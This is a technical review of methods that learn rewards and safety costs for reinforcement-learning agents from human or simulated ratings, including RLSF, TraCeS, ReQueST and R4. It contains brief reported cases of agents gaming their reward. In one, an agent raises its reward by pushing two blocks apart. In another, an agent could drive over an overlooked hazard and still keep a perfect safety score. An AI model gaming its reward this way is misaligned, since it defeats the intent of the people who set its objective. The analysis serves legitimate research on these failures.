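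The best number of rating classes probably depends on how many grades of success a rater can see. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human rater with Gemini, a model that reads images and text. Two classes worked best when a robot arm had to sweep a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or not. Three worked best when the arm had to open a drawer, which can be partly open. Four did worse in both tasks.

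### When "unsafe" is the bottom of the scale

An ordered scale combines safety and success into one quality, with "unsafe" at the low end. ReQueST's classifier doesn't order its labels, so it can predict that taking a bend at speed has a 50% chance of being "good", a 50% chance of being "unsafe" and no chance of being "neutral". A model of ordered ratings can't predict this, because "neutral" always lies between the other two.

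Suppose people rate half of these clips good and half unsafe. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is lowest when the clips have a scaled return of 0.5. The model then predicts "neutral" with 97% probability, although nobody gave that rating. An agent trained on this reward would treat the risky bend the same as harmless inaction. With the navigation constants, the same mixture of labels would give a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, and the agent would avoid the bend.

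White and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't try to separate segments with the same rating, so, like the fixed constants, it doesn't distinguish levels of severity within the bottom class.

The counting rule works best when class proportions are stable, but they change as the agent learns. Early on, nearly every clip is bad. Luu and colleagues found that many training batches then contained a single class, which left no sensible place for the boundaries, and the reward model drifted towards predicting the most common rating for every clip. They included every class in each batch and gave rare classes more weight in the loss. They also replaced cross-entropy with an absolute error, mainly to cope with Gemini's mistakes. Both changes helped, but the absolute error helped more. With a safety label, the imbalance would reverse later in training, since a competent agent produces few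 unsafe clips.

### Tuning, penalties and regression

Rose and colleagues kept the method and tuned its settings on simulated ratings. They recommend a sharpness near 1, which was best in four of the six combinations of robot and number of classes. This is far softer than in the example above. With k = 1, the segment at 0.5 has only a 37% chance of being neutral. They also recommend a different optimiser, two hidden layers, 5% dropout (switching off a random 5% of the network's units during training) and the arctangent as the activation function. Changing only the activation function to the arctangent raised the return on Cheetah with two classes from 130 to almost 300. But returns on that task were between 372 and 481 in the study's sharpness test, so much of the gain may be due to a weak starting configuration.

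They tried another probability formula, based on the squared distance between a segment's return and the middle of each class. It gave higher returns in some settings and lower ones in others. When classes differ in width, its predictions also don't switch exactly at the class boundaries. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, the middles of "bad" and "neutral" are 0.15 and 0.5, so the prediction switches at 0.325, and a segment at 0.31 counts as bad although it lies in the neutral range.

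*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* uses the ratings a second time, when training the agent. As well as maximising the learned reward, the agent pays a penalty for behaving like the clips in any class but the highest. Wu and colleagues summarise each class by the averages and covariances of its states and actions, and measure how far the agent's current behaviour is from that summary. The penalty has a weight of 1 for the lowest class, 0.5 for the next, and so on down. (Their printed update rule has the sign that would draw the agent towards the low-rated clips, which is presumably a misprint.)

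The addition raised average returns in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes, with ten runs each. Both exceptions used three classes. The 226% gain on Quadruped with five classes is doubtful because its figures are identical to those for Walker with four. The penalty is imprecise for safety, because a clip rated unsafe for a brief slip is mostly ordinary driving, and the agent is penalized for resembling that ordinary driving too.

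The cross-entropy loss in White and colleagues' formula does account for the order of the ratings. For the segment at 0.9 in the example, the loss is 4.2 if the person rated it neutral and 16.8 if the person rated it bad. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* that cross-entropy doesn't account for this order, and that a 3 should count as closer to a 4 than to a 1. Their objection is true of a classifier with separate outputs.

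Their remedy is to train the reward model on two losses at once. One is the original cross-entropy, and the other is the squared difference between the segment's return and a target calculated from its rating y:

$$\text{target} = \log\Big(1 + \alpha \sum_{t} y\Big)$$

The sum runs over the steps of the segment, and α is 0.5. Training also adjusts the weight of each loss. With simulated ratings on six tasks, the combination consistently beat the original method. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat an agent trained on the true reward in every task, though choosing that number afterwards favors the combination.

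The target reintroduces fixed reward values. For a 50-step segment, ratings of 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good) become targets of 0, 3.26 and 3.93, which puts neutral 83% of the way from bad to good. This spacing comes from a logarithm used to keep training stable, and no rater expressed it.

### Ordinal regression and ranking

Statisticians have a standard tool for ordered answers, called ordinal regression. Its most common form gives each item a score f and places thresholds θ between the classes. The probability that the rating is i or lower is

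$$P(\text{rating} \le i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,f(\sigma)-\theta_i}}$$

and the probability of a single class is the difference between two neighbouring values. Training fits the thresholds together with the score, by the same loss. White and colleagues instead recalculate the boundaries by counting. They also squeeze the returns into the range from 0 to 1, so one new clip with a very low return pushes all the others upwards. Ordinal regression needs no such rescaling.

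The two models are otherwise closer than they look. In White and colleagues' formula, the squared return appears in every exponent and cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{Q_\sigma(i+1)}{Q_\sigma(i)} = k\,(B_{i+2}-B_i)\,(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{i+1})$$

The log-odds between neighbouring classes increase linearly with the return and are zero at the boundary, as in some forms of ordinal regression. Unusually, the slope includes the factor B_{i+2} − B_i, the combined width of the two classes, so narrow classes are less sharply separated.

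However, learned thresholds don't measure severity. They lie far apart when people rarely confuse the classes on either side, and a difference can be easy to see without being serious. Two recent methods for training language models use ordinal regression. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns thresholds for graded comparisons of two answers instead of setting them by hand. *WildReward* (2026) applies ordinal regression to single answers with four levels of feedback. It doesn't assume equal intervals between the levels in training, but its final reward is the expected label on a scale from 1 to 4, which spaces them equally.

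*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that uses no boundaries. R4 draws one segment from each class, ranks the segments by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating. If segments rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so R4 uses smoothed ranks that allow training by gradient descent.

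Kharyal and colleagues criticise the older loss for pulling every return towards the middle of its class, which erases differences between segments with the same rating. The cancellation above supports this for the intermediate classes but not for the outer ones. In the example, "bad" has a probability of 96% at the middle of its range and 99.8% at the bottom, so the loss pushes segments with that rating to the bottom of the range.

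They also prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the reward model is flexible enough, R4's loss is at its minimum for exactly those reward functions that give a higher return to the higher-rated segment in every pair from different classes. Without extra assumptions, the ratings establish only this ordering. The strict labeller's ratings in Car Racing therefore show that the penalty for a step on the grass is larger than the reward for 14 tiles, but they can't distinguish a penalty of 20 from a penalty of 200.

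R4 did better than the original method with human ratings. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. With 100 ratings from each person, the average return for the hopper was 1,410 under R4 and 724 under the original method. The participants chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes, sometimes with a single clip in a class. Since the original method is sensitive to the number of classes and their balance, the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be with three well-filled classes.

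## How is one label for a whole segment divided among its steps?

Rating methods require a clip's step rewards to add up to a return that fits its rating. With a safety verdict, one unsafe step usually makes the whole clip unsafe, however good the rest was. If a labeller calls a 50-step clip of Car Racing unsafe, the car touched the grass at least once, but the label doesn't show when or for how long. Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps caused the label.

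A learner gets far more information from a safe label than from an unsafe one. A safe label means that all 50 steps were safe. An unsafe label means only that at least one step was unsafe, which leaves 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible combinations of safe and unsafe steps, or about a million billion. To narrow them down, a method has to compare unsafe segments with safe ones that contain some of the same behaviour.

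In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) tell the labeller to mark a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. They expect less consistent answers if people count the unsafe states or follow their own judgement. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the same rule for AI agents that operate a computer. A detector checks for forbidden events after every action, and a single forbidden event makes the entire run unsafe.

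Learning from one label per segment is a multiple-instance learning problem. In multiple-instance learning, a bag of instances has one label, which is positive if at least one instance is positive (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, *SafeMIL*, 2025). Here the segment is the bag, its steps are the instances, and "positive" means unsafe.

### Multiplying the steps together

Let p_t be a classifier's estimate of the probability that step t is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so if the steps are independent, its probability of being safe is the product

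$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

This product shrinks quickly as segments get longer.

| Each step's probability of being safe | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

The natural way to train the classifier is to minimise −log P for each safe segment and −log(1 − P) for each unsafe one. The loss for a safe segment splits into one term per step, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The loss for an unsafe segment doesn't split this way. A small change in log p_t changes that loss by P/(1 − P) times as much.

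An untrained classifier might put every step at 50%. For a 50-step segment, P is then about one in a million billion, so P/(1 − P) is practically zero and an unsafe label has almost no effect on the classifier. But if P is 0.999, the same factor is 999, and one unsafe label changes the classifier drastically. When Chirra and colleagues trained on this loss with one label per run, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

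### Giving every step its segment's label

Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), replaces the troublesome 1 − P with the product of the individual terms 1 − p_t. The loss then splits into steps for both labels:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\sum_t \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\sum_t \log(1-p_t)$$

RLSF splits every segment into steps, gives each step its segment's label, shuffles the steps and trains an ordinary classifier on them. This labels every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe, even though some of those steps are usually safe.

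Chirra and colleagues prove that the new loss is never lower than the original, so reducing it also limits the original, but this bound can be very loose. For example, if a 50-step segment has one unsafe step, and an excellent classifier gives that step a 1% chance of being safe and each of the other 49 a 99% chance, the original loss is about 0.006 and the new one is about 226. RLSF therefore depends less on this bound than on the same step appearing in many segments with different labels.

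If a step occurs n_safe times in safe segments and n_unsafe times in unsafe ones, its part of the loss is −n_safe log p − n_unsafe log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

For each step, the classifier converges to the share of segments containing that step that are safe, with repeated visits counted separately. RLSF then uses this share to define a cost function, which scores unsafe behaviour separately from the task reward. The function assigns a step 1 if its share is below one half and 0 otherwise.

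| What the step shows | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | Share safe | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0 |
| Road before a bend where the car usually crashes | 3 | 9 | 25% | 1 |
| The crash | 0 | 9 | 0% | 1 |

The open road appears in ten unsafe segments because something went wrong elsewhere in them, but it also appears in 30 safe ones, so RLSF treats it as safe. The road before the bend is just as harmless, but RLSF wrongly assigns it a cost because the car went on to crash in nine of the 12 segments that include it. That count depends on how the agent drives. If the agent learned to brake and this added six safe segments, the unsafe share would fall to 9 out of 18 and the cost would drop to 0.

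### Is an agent with a safe score really safe?

The error in the table overstates cost, and Chirra and colleagues argue that all of RLSF's errors do. Under the strict rule, a truly unsafe step can't occur in a safe segment, so its share is zero and it correctly gets a cost of 1. The only possible error is to give a safe step a cost of 1. The learned cost of any behaviour is therefore at least its true cost, so an agent that keeps the learned total within a limit also keeps the true total within it.

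The proof assumes that the labeller never misses an unsafe step. Suppose a patch of oil appears in ten segments that are otherwise safe, and the labeller overlooks it in six. Then 60% of the segments containing oil are labelled safe, so driving over it is treated as safe. An agent could do this on every run and still get a perfect safety score. If the labeller had overlooked the oil in only four segments, the share would be 40% and driving over it would be correctly treated as unsafe. The cutoff of one half therefore works when labellers occasionally miss a hazard, but not when they usually miss it.

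The proof also holds only if every state appears in the labelled data. If a state never appears, its share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The neural network still produces a number for that state, based on similar-looking states, but the proof doesn't guarantee that this number is cautious. For example, if the car in the data has only left the road onto grass, the network may score the edge of a cliff as if it were more road.

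The formula describes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network shares its weights across all of them, so even with perfect labels and full coverage, it can give a rare hazard that resembles ordinary road too high a probability of being safe. The guarantee is best read as describing the direction in which errors tend to go.

Excessive caution is hard to correct because the agent's behaviour determines which labels arrive next. If the learned cost wrongly marks a region as unsafe, the agent stays away and never collects the safe segments that would correct the mistake, whereas it does visit and get labels for regions wrongly marked as safe. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this effect and the forgetting of old labels made agents too cautious when the system kept only the last 100,000 labelled steps, or about two rounds of data.

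The limit can also be relaxed by a constant to make up for the exaggerated costs. In a task where a simulated car has to circle without crossing a boundary, the agent's reward rose as the constant grew. The guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the exaggeration, which nobody knows in advance.

### Tests with a simulated labeller

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. A script generated all the labels from the true cost function, so the labels contained no mistakes. The researchers compared the agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that maximises reward under a limit on cost, and gave it the true costs.

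RLSF reached roughly 80% or more of the known-cost return in seven of the 11 tasks. The comparison is demanding because it sets RLSF's average over six training runs against PPO-Lagrangian's best run. But the tasks differed in how much credit assignment they required. The table shows eight of the 11.

| Task | Steps per label | Runs shown | Labels, roughly | Share of known-cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
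| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 4,170 | 94% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,925 | 1,925 | 83% |
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 890 | 80% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 1,063 | 65% |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 94% |
| Car Goal | 1 | 3,867 | 3.9 million | 89% |
| Car Push | 1 | 3,368 | 3.4 million | 50% |
| Point Push | 1 | 6,409 | 6.4 million | 45% |

In the first four tasks, one label covered an entire run. Walker2d and Hopper limit a robot's speed, and the Circle tasks require it to stay between two boundaries. The Walker2d result is impressive because the agent learned from 4,170 one-word labels, each covering 1,000 steps, and broke the speed limit on only 0.05% of steps. In Point Circle, the agent was outside the boundaries on 1.9% of steps. Two baselines imitated good runs and avoided bad ones without dividing the labels among steps. They were outside on 11% and 35% of steps, even though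 they had labels for every run.

The Goal and Push tasks had a label for every step, so no label had to be divided among steps. A script can produce 7.9 million labels for Point Goal, but a person would need about 4,400 hours, even at two seconds per label. The system had already reduced the number of labels by requesting them only for runs with enough unfamiliar states.

Another test suggests that RLSF learned to identify real hazards, not just behavior specific to one robot. Chirra and colleagues used the cost function learned with Point, a simple rolling robot, to train Doggo, a four-legged one. They had left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the classifier's input so that the costs could transfer. In the Circle task, Doggo broke the rule on 0.18% of steps with the transferred costs and 0.63% with the true costs, but its return was also lower, at 2.0 compared with 2.7.

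### How long should a segment be?

RLSF marks a harmless step as safe only if at least half of its appearances are in safe segments. Suppose 1% of steps are unsafe, scattered at random. In a segment of k steps, the other k − 1 are all safe with probability 0.99^(k−1). This probability falls below one half when segments reach 70 steps, and at that length or longer, RLSF would, on average, mark every harmless step as unsafe. If 10% of steps are unsafe, the same happens at eight steps.

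In practice, unsafe steps tend to come in clusters, which allows longer segments. A robot that crosses a boundary usually stays on the wrong side for a while, so a run with 50 unsafe steps may contain just one incident. This may be why one label per 1,000 steps worked for limits on speed and position. Once the agent produces some safe runs, the label on each one also marks all 1,000 of its steps as safe.

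In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so nearly every step in an unsafe run is harmless. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in Point Goal, the learned costs were much too high and performance dropped sharply. They also used one-step labels in the driving scenarios, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, and a classifier learns nothing from labels that are all the same.

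A 1,000-step run needs 1,000 labels with one-step segments, 20 with 50-step segments, and one if the segment is the whole run. The best length depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long they last, and it should grow as the agent improves. A team could start with short segments and lengthen them once most are safe. Chirra and colleagues kept one length throughout each task.

### Finding the step where the verdict changes

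Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) return to the product rule in *TraCeS*, a revision of Low and Kumar's 2025 paper. They have the labeller judge whether a run, from its start up to some step, is still acceptable or already contains a violation. They assume that a violation is permanent, so a run that is unacceptable at step 40 is still unacceptable at step 60. If the run was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

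A network reads the run one step at a time and produces a number q_t between 0 and 1 for each step. The predicted probability that the run is still acceptable is the product of these numbers so far:

$$P(\text{no violation by step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} q_k$$

Each q_t is the factor by which that step changes the probability, and the cost of the step is −log q_t. Suppose the probability after each of four steps is 0.98, 0.95, 0.19 and 0.19. The second step has a factor of 0.97 and a cost of 0.03. The third has a factor of 0.2 and a cost of 1.6, which is nearly all of the total. The fourth has a cost of zero, although the run has already failed by then. RLSF would have given all four steps the same label.

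This is the kind of product that Chirra and colleagues could not train on, but Low and colleagues add several safeguards. The network outputs log q_t directly, so training adds logarithms instead of multiplying the q_t values, and no step's logarithm can go below −7. Most runs had a label every 20 steps, which gives the network some short products to learn from. The network was also usually pretrained on existing labelled data. In four tasks where it started from scratch, the agents earned less reward, but their average costs stayed within the limit.

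In tests on 12 simulated tasks, a run was acceptable if it had at most 25 unsafe steps. TraCeS was given neither this limit nor labels showing which steps were unsafe. Its agents still averaged fewer than 25 unsafe steps per run in all 12 tasks, even with only 1,000 labelled runs per task. However, the agents for one task averaged 24.7, so many of their individual runs may well have exceeded the limit.

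TraCeS earned a higher return than RLSF in six of the eight tasks that RLSF's software supports. RLSF was usually more cautious, averaging under three unsafe steps in four of the tasks and 5.8 in a fifth, but it exceeded the limit in another, with an average of 33.8.

In Walker2d, RLSF averaged 0.3 unsafe steps and earned more reward than TraCeS, which averaged 24.1. The comparison may be unfair to RLSF, because Low and colleagues say they labelled its data with the same strategy as TraCeS's. That strategy counts a run with up to 25 unsafe steps as safe, which violates RLSF's assumption that safe segments contain no unsafe steps.

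The learned costs peaked near the step where the true count passed 25, and steps with no true cost received less than the average. Low and colleagues take this as evidence of accurate credit assignment. The peak shows that TraCeS can find when the verdict changes, but the 26th unsafe step is no more dangerous than any of the first 25. They accept that the credits substitute for the hidden costs rather than reconstruct them.

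### Fewer labels and wrong labels

A label every 20 steps gives a 1,000-step run 50 labels. Low and colleagues also trained agents with only one label per run, given at the end of each of 5,000 runs. This was enough to keep the average cost within the limit of 25 in two of four tasks. The average was 17 for Ant, a four-legged robot, and 6 for CarRun, a car on a track. It exceeded the limit in AntRun, in which a four-legged robot runs between boundaries, at 27, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, at 51.

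When 1,000 runs were labelled every 100 steps instead of every 20, Ant's average cost fell slightly, from 16 to 14. Walker2d's rose from 23 to 28, and its return fell by about a sixth. Low and colleagues suggest that a good walker operates close to the speed limit, where small errors in the credits matter more.

They also flipped some of the labels at random, again with 1,000 labelled runs. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, and the limit is 25.

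| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16 | 16 | 24 | 17 |
| Hopper | 18 | 34 | 27 | 49 |
| AntRun | 23 | 21 | 19 | 26 |
| CarRun | 21 | 18 | 12 | 27 |

Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which fits the results on three of the tasks with up to 10% of labels wrong, although AntRun's return fell by about a quarter at 10%. Hopper is an exception because it went over the limit with only 5% of labels wrong.

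In the one test with human labels, a person watched runs of the HalfCheetah robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. Each method was trained three times, with 100 labelled runs each time. The same person then judged ten new runs from each trained agent without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs (67%) with TraCeS and 15 of 30 (50%) with RLSF, but this is too few runs to rank the methods.

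### When the label depends on what came before

RLSF scores each step by itself, so it can't learn a rule in which the same step is sometimes safe and sometimes not. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, used such rules to test a forerunner of TraCeS. In one, a robot could leave a safe zone, but for no more than 15% of the last 20 steps. The third step outside is then acceptable and the fourth is a violation, even if the robot is in exactly the same place. ("Non-Markovian" means that the current state doesn't contain everything that matters.)

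Their network carries a summary of the run from step to step and multiplies the steps' probabilities of being safe. The agent also receives the summary, so it can track how much of its allowance it has used. Agents without the summary did worse in three tasks, though they still performed decently in most. The network classified 97–99% of runs correctly, but it needed about 400,000 runs per task, all labelled by a script.

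*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole run as a bag and its steps as instances whose order matters. In one of its five tasks, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure gives any reward, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. In Car Racing, the recorded state also omits whether the car has already visited the tile, which the "good" label depends on.

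One study compared a network that scores each step alone with three networks that have a memory. The simplest of the three predicts the total reward for the run so far, and a step's reward is the change in that prediction. The other two use the memory to score each step directly, then add up the scores. One of these two also receives the current step separately, so its memory only has to store the past.

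| Network, in the key task | Error in the run's total | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts running total | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, scores steps | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Memory plus current step, scores steps | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The network that predicts running totals was the most accurate for whole runs, but its step rewards were almost as poor as those of the network with no memory. A model can predict a labeller's verdicts well and still assign credit to the steps badly. Testing it on held-out segment labels would not reveal this, so a developer needs at least a few step labels for testing.

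Early and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by swapping labels between runs. With fewer than 30% of its labels wrong, the best network outperformed the network with no memory trained on perfect labels on nearly every measure. The original labels came from a program and gave each run's exact total reward, which is much more information than "safe" or "unsafe".

### Learning from bad runs alone

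Sometimes the only labelled examples are failures, such as accident reports, alongside many unlabelled recordings. For this case, Burnwal and colleagues propose SafeMIL, which compares a group of bad runs with a group of K runs drawn at random from the unlabelled data. If a fraction α of the unlabelled runs are good, the random group includes at least one good run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. With half the runs good and K = 8, this probability is 99.6%. SafeMIL learns a cost for each step so that the total cost per run is higher, on average, in the bad group.

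To save computation, SafeMIL can use short pieces of runs, but a piece of a bad run may be harmless. Burnwal and colleagues rely on averaging to handle this. With enough pieces in each group, the bad group should still have a higher total cost. They report median safety 3.7 times better than the best earlier method. *OSIL* (2026) also learns step costs from bad runs, and it trains its network to represent steps from the same run similarly so that the costs can reflect context. This could make it harder to distinguish the harmful steps of a run from the harmless ones.

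### Pressing stop

A labeller can avoid much of the guesswork by stopping the clip at the first unsafe moment. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from such labels and assigns some of the cost to earlier steps, so that an agent gets some warning before the final one. A network predicts from each partial run whether it will end in a stop, and the cost of a step is the rise in that prediction.

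If the predictions at four successive steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 before the labeller stops the clip, the method assigns those steps costs of 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.30. It then adds the missing 0.10 to the last step, so the costs always sum to 1. Gelo and colleagues prove that dividing the label this way leaves the best policy unchanged, however poor the predictions are, because every run keeps its original total. The proof applies to undiscounted sums. With discounting, a cost counts for more when it moves to an earlier step, so the totals no longer match exactly.

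The method reduced violations roughly fivefold in simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, with no statistically significant loss of return. A program pressed stop in both tasks. When Gelo and colleagues moved the stops by up to 15 steps or flipped the labels of 20% of runs in the driving task, violations rose less with this method than with two simpler ones.

They caution that the costs reflect statistical association, not causation. The road before the bend would again be assigned some of the cost, since a crash often follows it. This prediction is correct for the agent that made the recordings but a false alarm for a new agent that brakes in time. Because the method learns only from old recordings, it gets no new safe runs to correct the error.

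## Which segments should people label?

An agent trained on old recordings can only learn about the dangers they contain. Recordings of careful drivers contain few accidents, and an untrained agent that collects more examples itself has to cause the accidents. In the cliff-edge version of the apple game, Rahtz and colleagues found that a conventional agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to.

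If people label only clips from the agent's own training, they may never see some dangers. In the navigation task by Reddy and colleagues, the agent trains from the bottom-left corner of a square. The goal is close by and the trap is near the top-right corner, so the agent soon finds the goal and never produces a clip of the trap. If it later has to start from the top-right corner, it will be relying on a reward model trained without any labelled examples of the trap.

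ReQueST avoids this problem by generating clips in a world model, so a labeller can watch a car leave the road without any real car doing so. The world model still has to be trained on real recordings. Reddy and colleagues used recordings of random actions, which can lead to unsafe states. They argue that one world model can serve many tasks, so researchers need not collect new recordings for each one, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random actions.

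### Four aims for a clip

Ideally, a method would choose the clip whose labels improve the final agent most. Nobody can calculate that improvement, because it depends on every way the agent might behave after the update and on an environment the agent hasn't seen. ReQueST instead uses four substitute objectives. In each round, it generates one clip for each objective, collects the labels and retrains the reward model.

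| Aim | Purpose | Typical clip in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest disagreement | find steps where a label would change the predictions | the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | expose bad behaviour that the model rates highly | the car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | collect more unsafe examples | the car leaves the road as fast as it can |
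| Greatest novelty | cover behaviour unlike the labelled clips | the car stands still |

The last clip looks dull, but it is novel because the car is moving in most of the training data.

Disagreement measures how far the four networks' predictions p₁ to p₄ are from their average p. For a single step it is

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{c}p_i(c)\log\frac{p_i(c)}{p(c)}$$

and the score of a clip τ is the average over its steps. If all four networks give a step a 10% chance of being unsafe and otherwise call it good, the disagreement is zero. If three predict no danger and one predicts 40%, the first three contribute 0.105 each and the fourth 0.311, for an average of 0.157, so the search will prefer to ask about this step.

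The measure is also zero when all four networks give a wheel on the kerb a 50% chance of being unsafe. This is useful because another label won't settle a case that people find ambiguous. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the labeller can stop once the clips with the highest disagreement are hard for a person to judge too.

Novelty doesn't depend on the reward model, so it helps early on, when the disagreement of barely trained networks means little. The method compares the compressed frames f(s) of a new clip with those of every clip in the labelled set D:

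$$J_n(\tau)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau'\in D}\frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|}\sum_{s\in\tau,\;s'\in\tau'}e^{-\|f(s)-f(s')\|}$$

Identical frames have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. Novelty is minus the average similarity.

### Keeping the clips realistic

For each aim J, an optimiser adjusts the clip step by step to maximise

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)$$

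where p_φ(τ) is the probability that the world model assigns to the clip. The constant λ sets the price of being unrealistic. When λ is 1, a clip that is 100 times less probable has to score 4.6 points higher on J to be chosen.

The two tasks used opposite extremes of λ. In navigation, Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0 and reduced each clip to one step, from the starting corner to any point in the square. The agent can't jump that far, since it moves less than 0.01 units per step, but the labeller only has to judge where it lands. In Car Racing, even high values of λ gave incomprehensible clips, so they started each clip from a real recorded frame and required every later frame to follow from the world model, a setting they write as λ = ∞.

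Each extreme worked best in a different task. A single frame of a point in a square makes sense wherever the point is, but a labeller can't judge a car that changes position between frames.

### Tests with simulated users

A program with access to the true reward gave all the labels in these experiments. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with collecting clips in the real training environment, either by letting the agent follow its current reward model or by taking random actions. They ran each method with three random seeds.

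In the navigation task, the agents started in one corner during training and in the other during testing. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. According to Leike and Reddy, however, that agent reached the goal in about 60% to 80% of its runs. The baselines' reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

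Searching for clips with high predicted reward also corrected a mistake in the reward model before the agent could exploit it. The first demonstrations contained neutral steps in the bottom left and good ones a little further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going even further up and to the right was better, so the first high-reward clips were in the top-right corner, far past the goal. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later high-reward clips were inside the goal.

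Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour imagined clips, and they describe part of it as a sanity check. They also wrote the rules of motion by hand, so the result doesn't depend on a learned simulator. When they started the agents in the training corner instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. Their handwritten-digit task showed a similar pattern. When the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, a classifier trained with ReQueST did much better than the baselines on 0 to 4 but had no such advantage on 5 to 9. Real examples are at least as useful as imagined ones if they cover what the agent will face.

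In Car Racing, ReQueST outperformed both baselines even though the training and test environments were the same. Its return peaked near 1,700, while theirs stayed under 1,000. The baselines' clips had little variety and rarely showed the car off the road, so their reward models couldn't separate the three classes well. Imagined clips can therefore help when ordinary behaviour seldom produces one of the labels, even if the environment stays the same.

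Choosing clips by the four aims contributed to the gain. Another baseline drew clips from the world model at random instead. ReQueST clearly beat it in Car Racing and learned faster than it in the other two tasks.

Reddy and colleagues then left out one aim at a time. In navigation, results got worse only when they left out the high-disagreement clips. In Car Racing, leaving out the lowest-reward clips hurt most. They include that aim because it supplies unsafe examples, not because they think it approximates the value of a label. But a search for low predicted reward finds dangers that resemble those the reward model already scores low. An unfamiliar hazard that looks like ordinary road will get an ordinary predicted reward, and only the disagreement and novelty clips have much chance of showing it to a labeler.

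### Human contractors in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether ReQueST would work with real people and first-person 3D images. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the apple game and produced about 15,000 recordings. They were told to go everywhere and look at everything, but never to fall off the edge. They had to explore, not just collect apples, because the world model has to predict what happens all over the arena.

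Labelling took only ten hours. One contractor drew reward curves for 500 clips of random actions in the world model. The system then generated 200 more clips, half with the highest predicted reward and half with the lowest, and a contractor drew curves for those as well. The system did not use disagreement or novelty to choose clips. The agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 curves, so demonstrations required much more human effort than labels.

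In the cliff-edge game, training with ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than training with the conventional algorithm. Contractors caused all the remaining falls by accident while exploring, since the agent never trained in the real game. The ReQueST agent performed worse, eating two apples on average, while the conventional agent learned to eat all three.

Rahtz and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether a team has to produce accidents to learn from them. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model on the rest, and collected new curves on its clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. Because the contractors already marked closeness to the edge as dangerous, the world model didn't need to simulate a fall.

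That only works if there is some visible sign before the danger. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant. They suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups, in the hope that the world model generalises.

A second version of the game tested a less obvious kind of danger. The agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so an agent could raise its reward by pushing them apart. The conventional algorithm learned to do this and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST's agent instead took its reward from the contractors' curves, which were negative near the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

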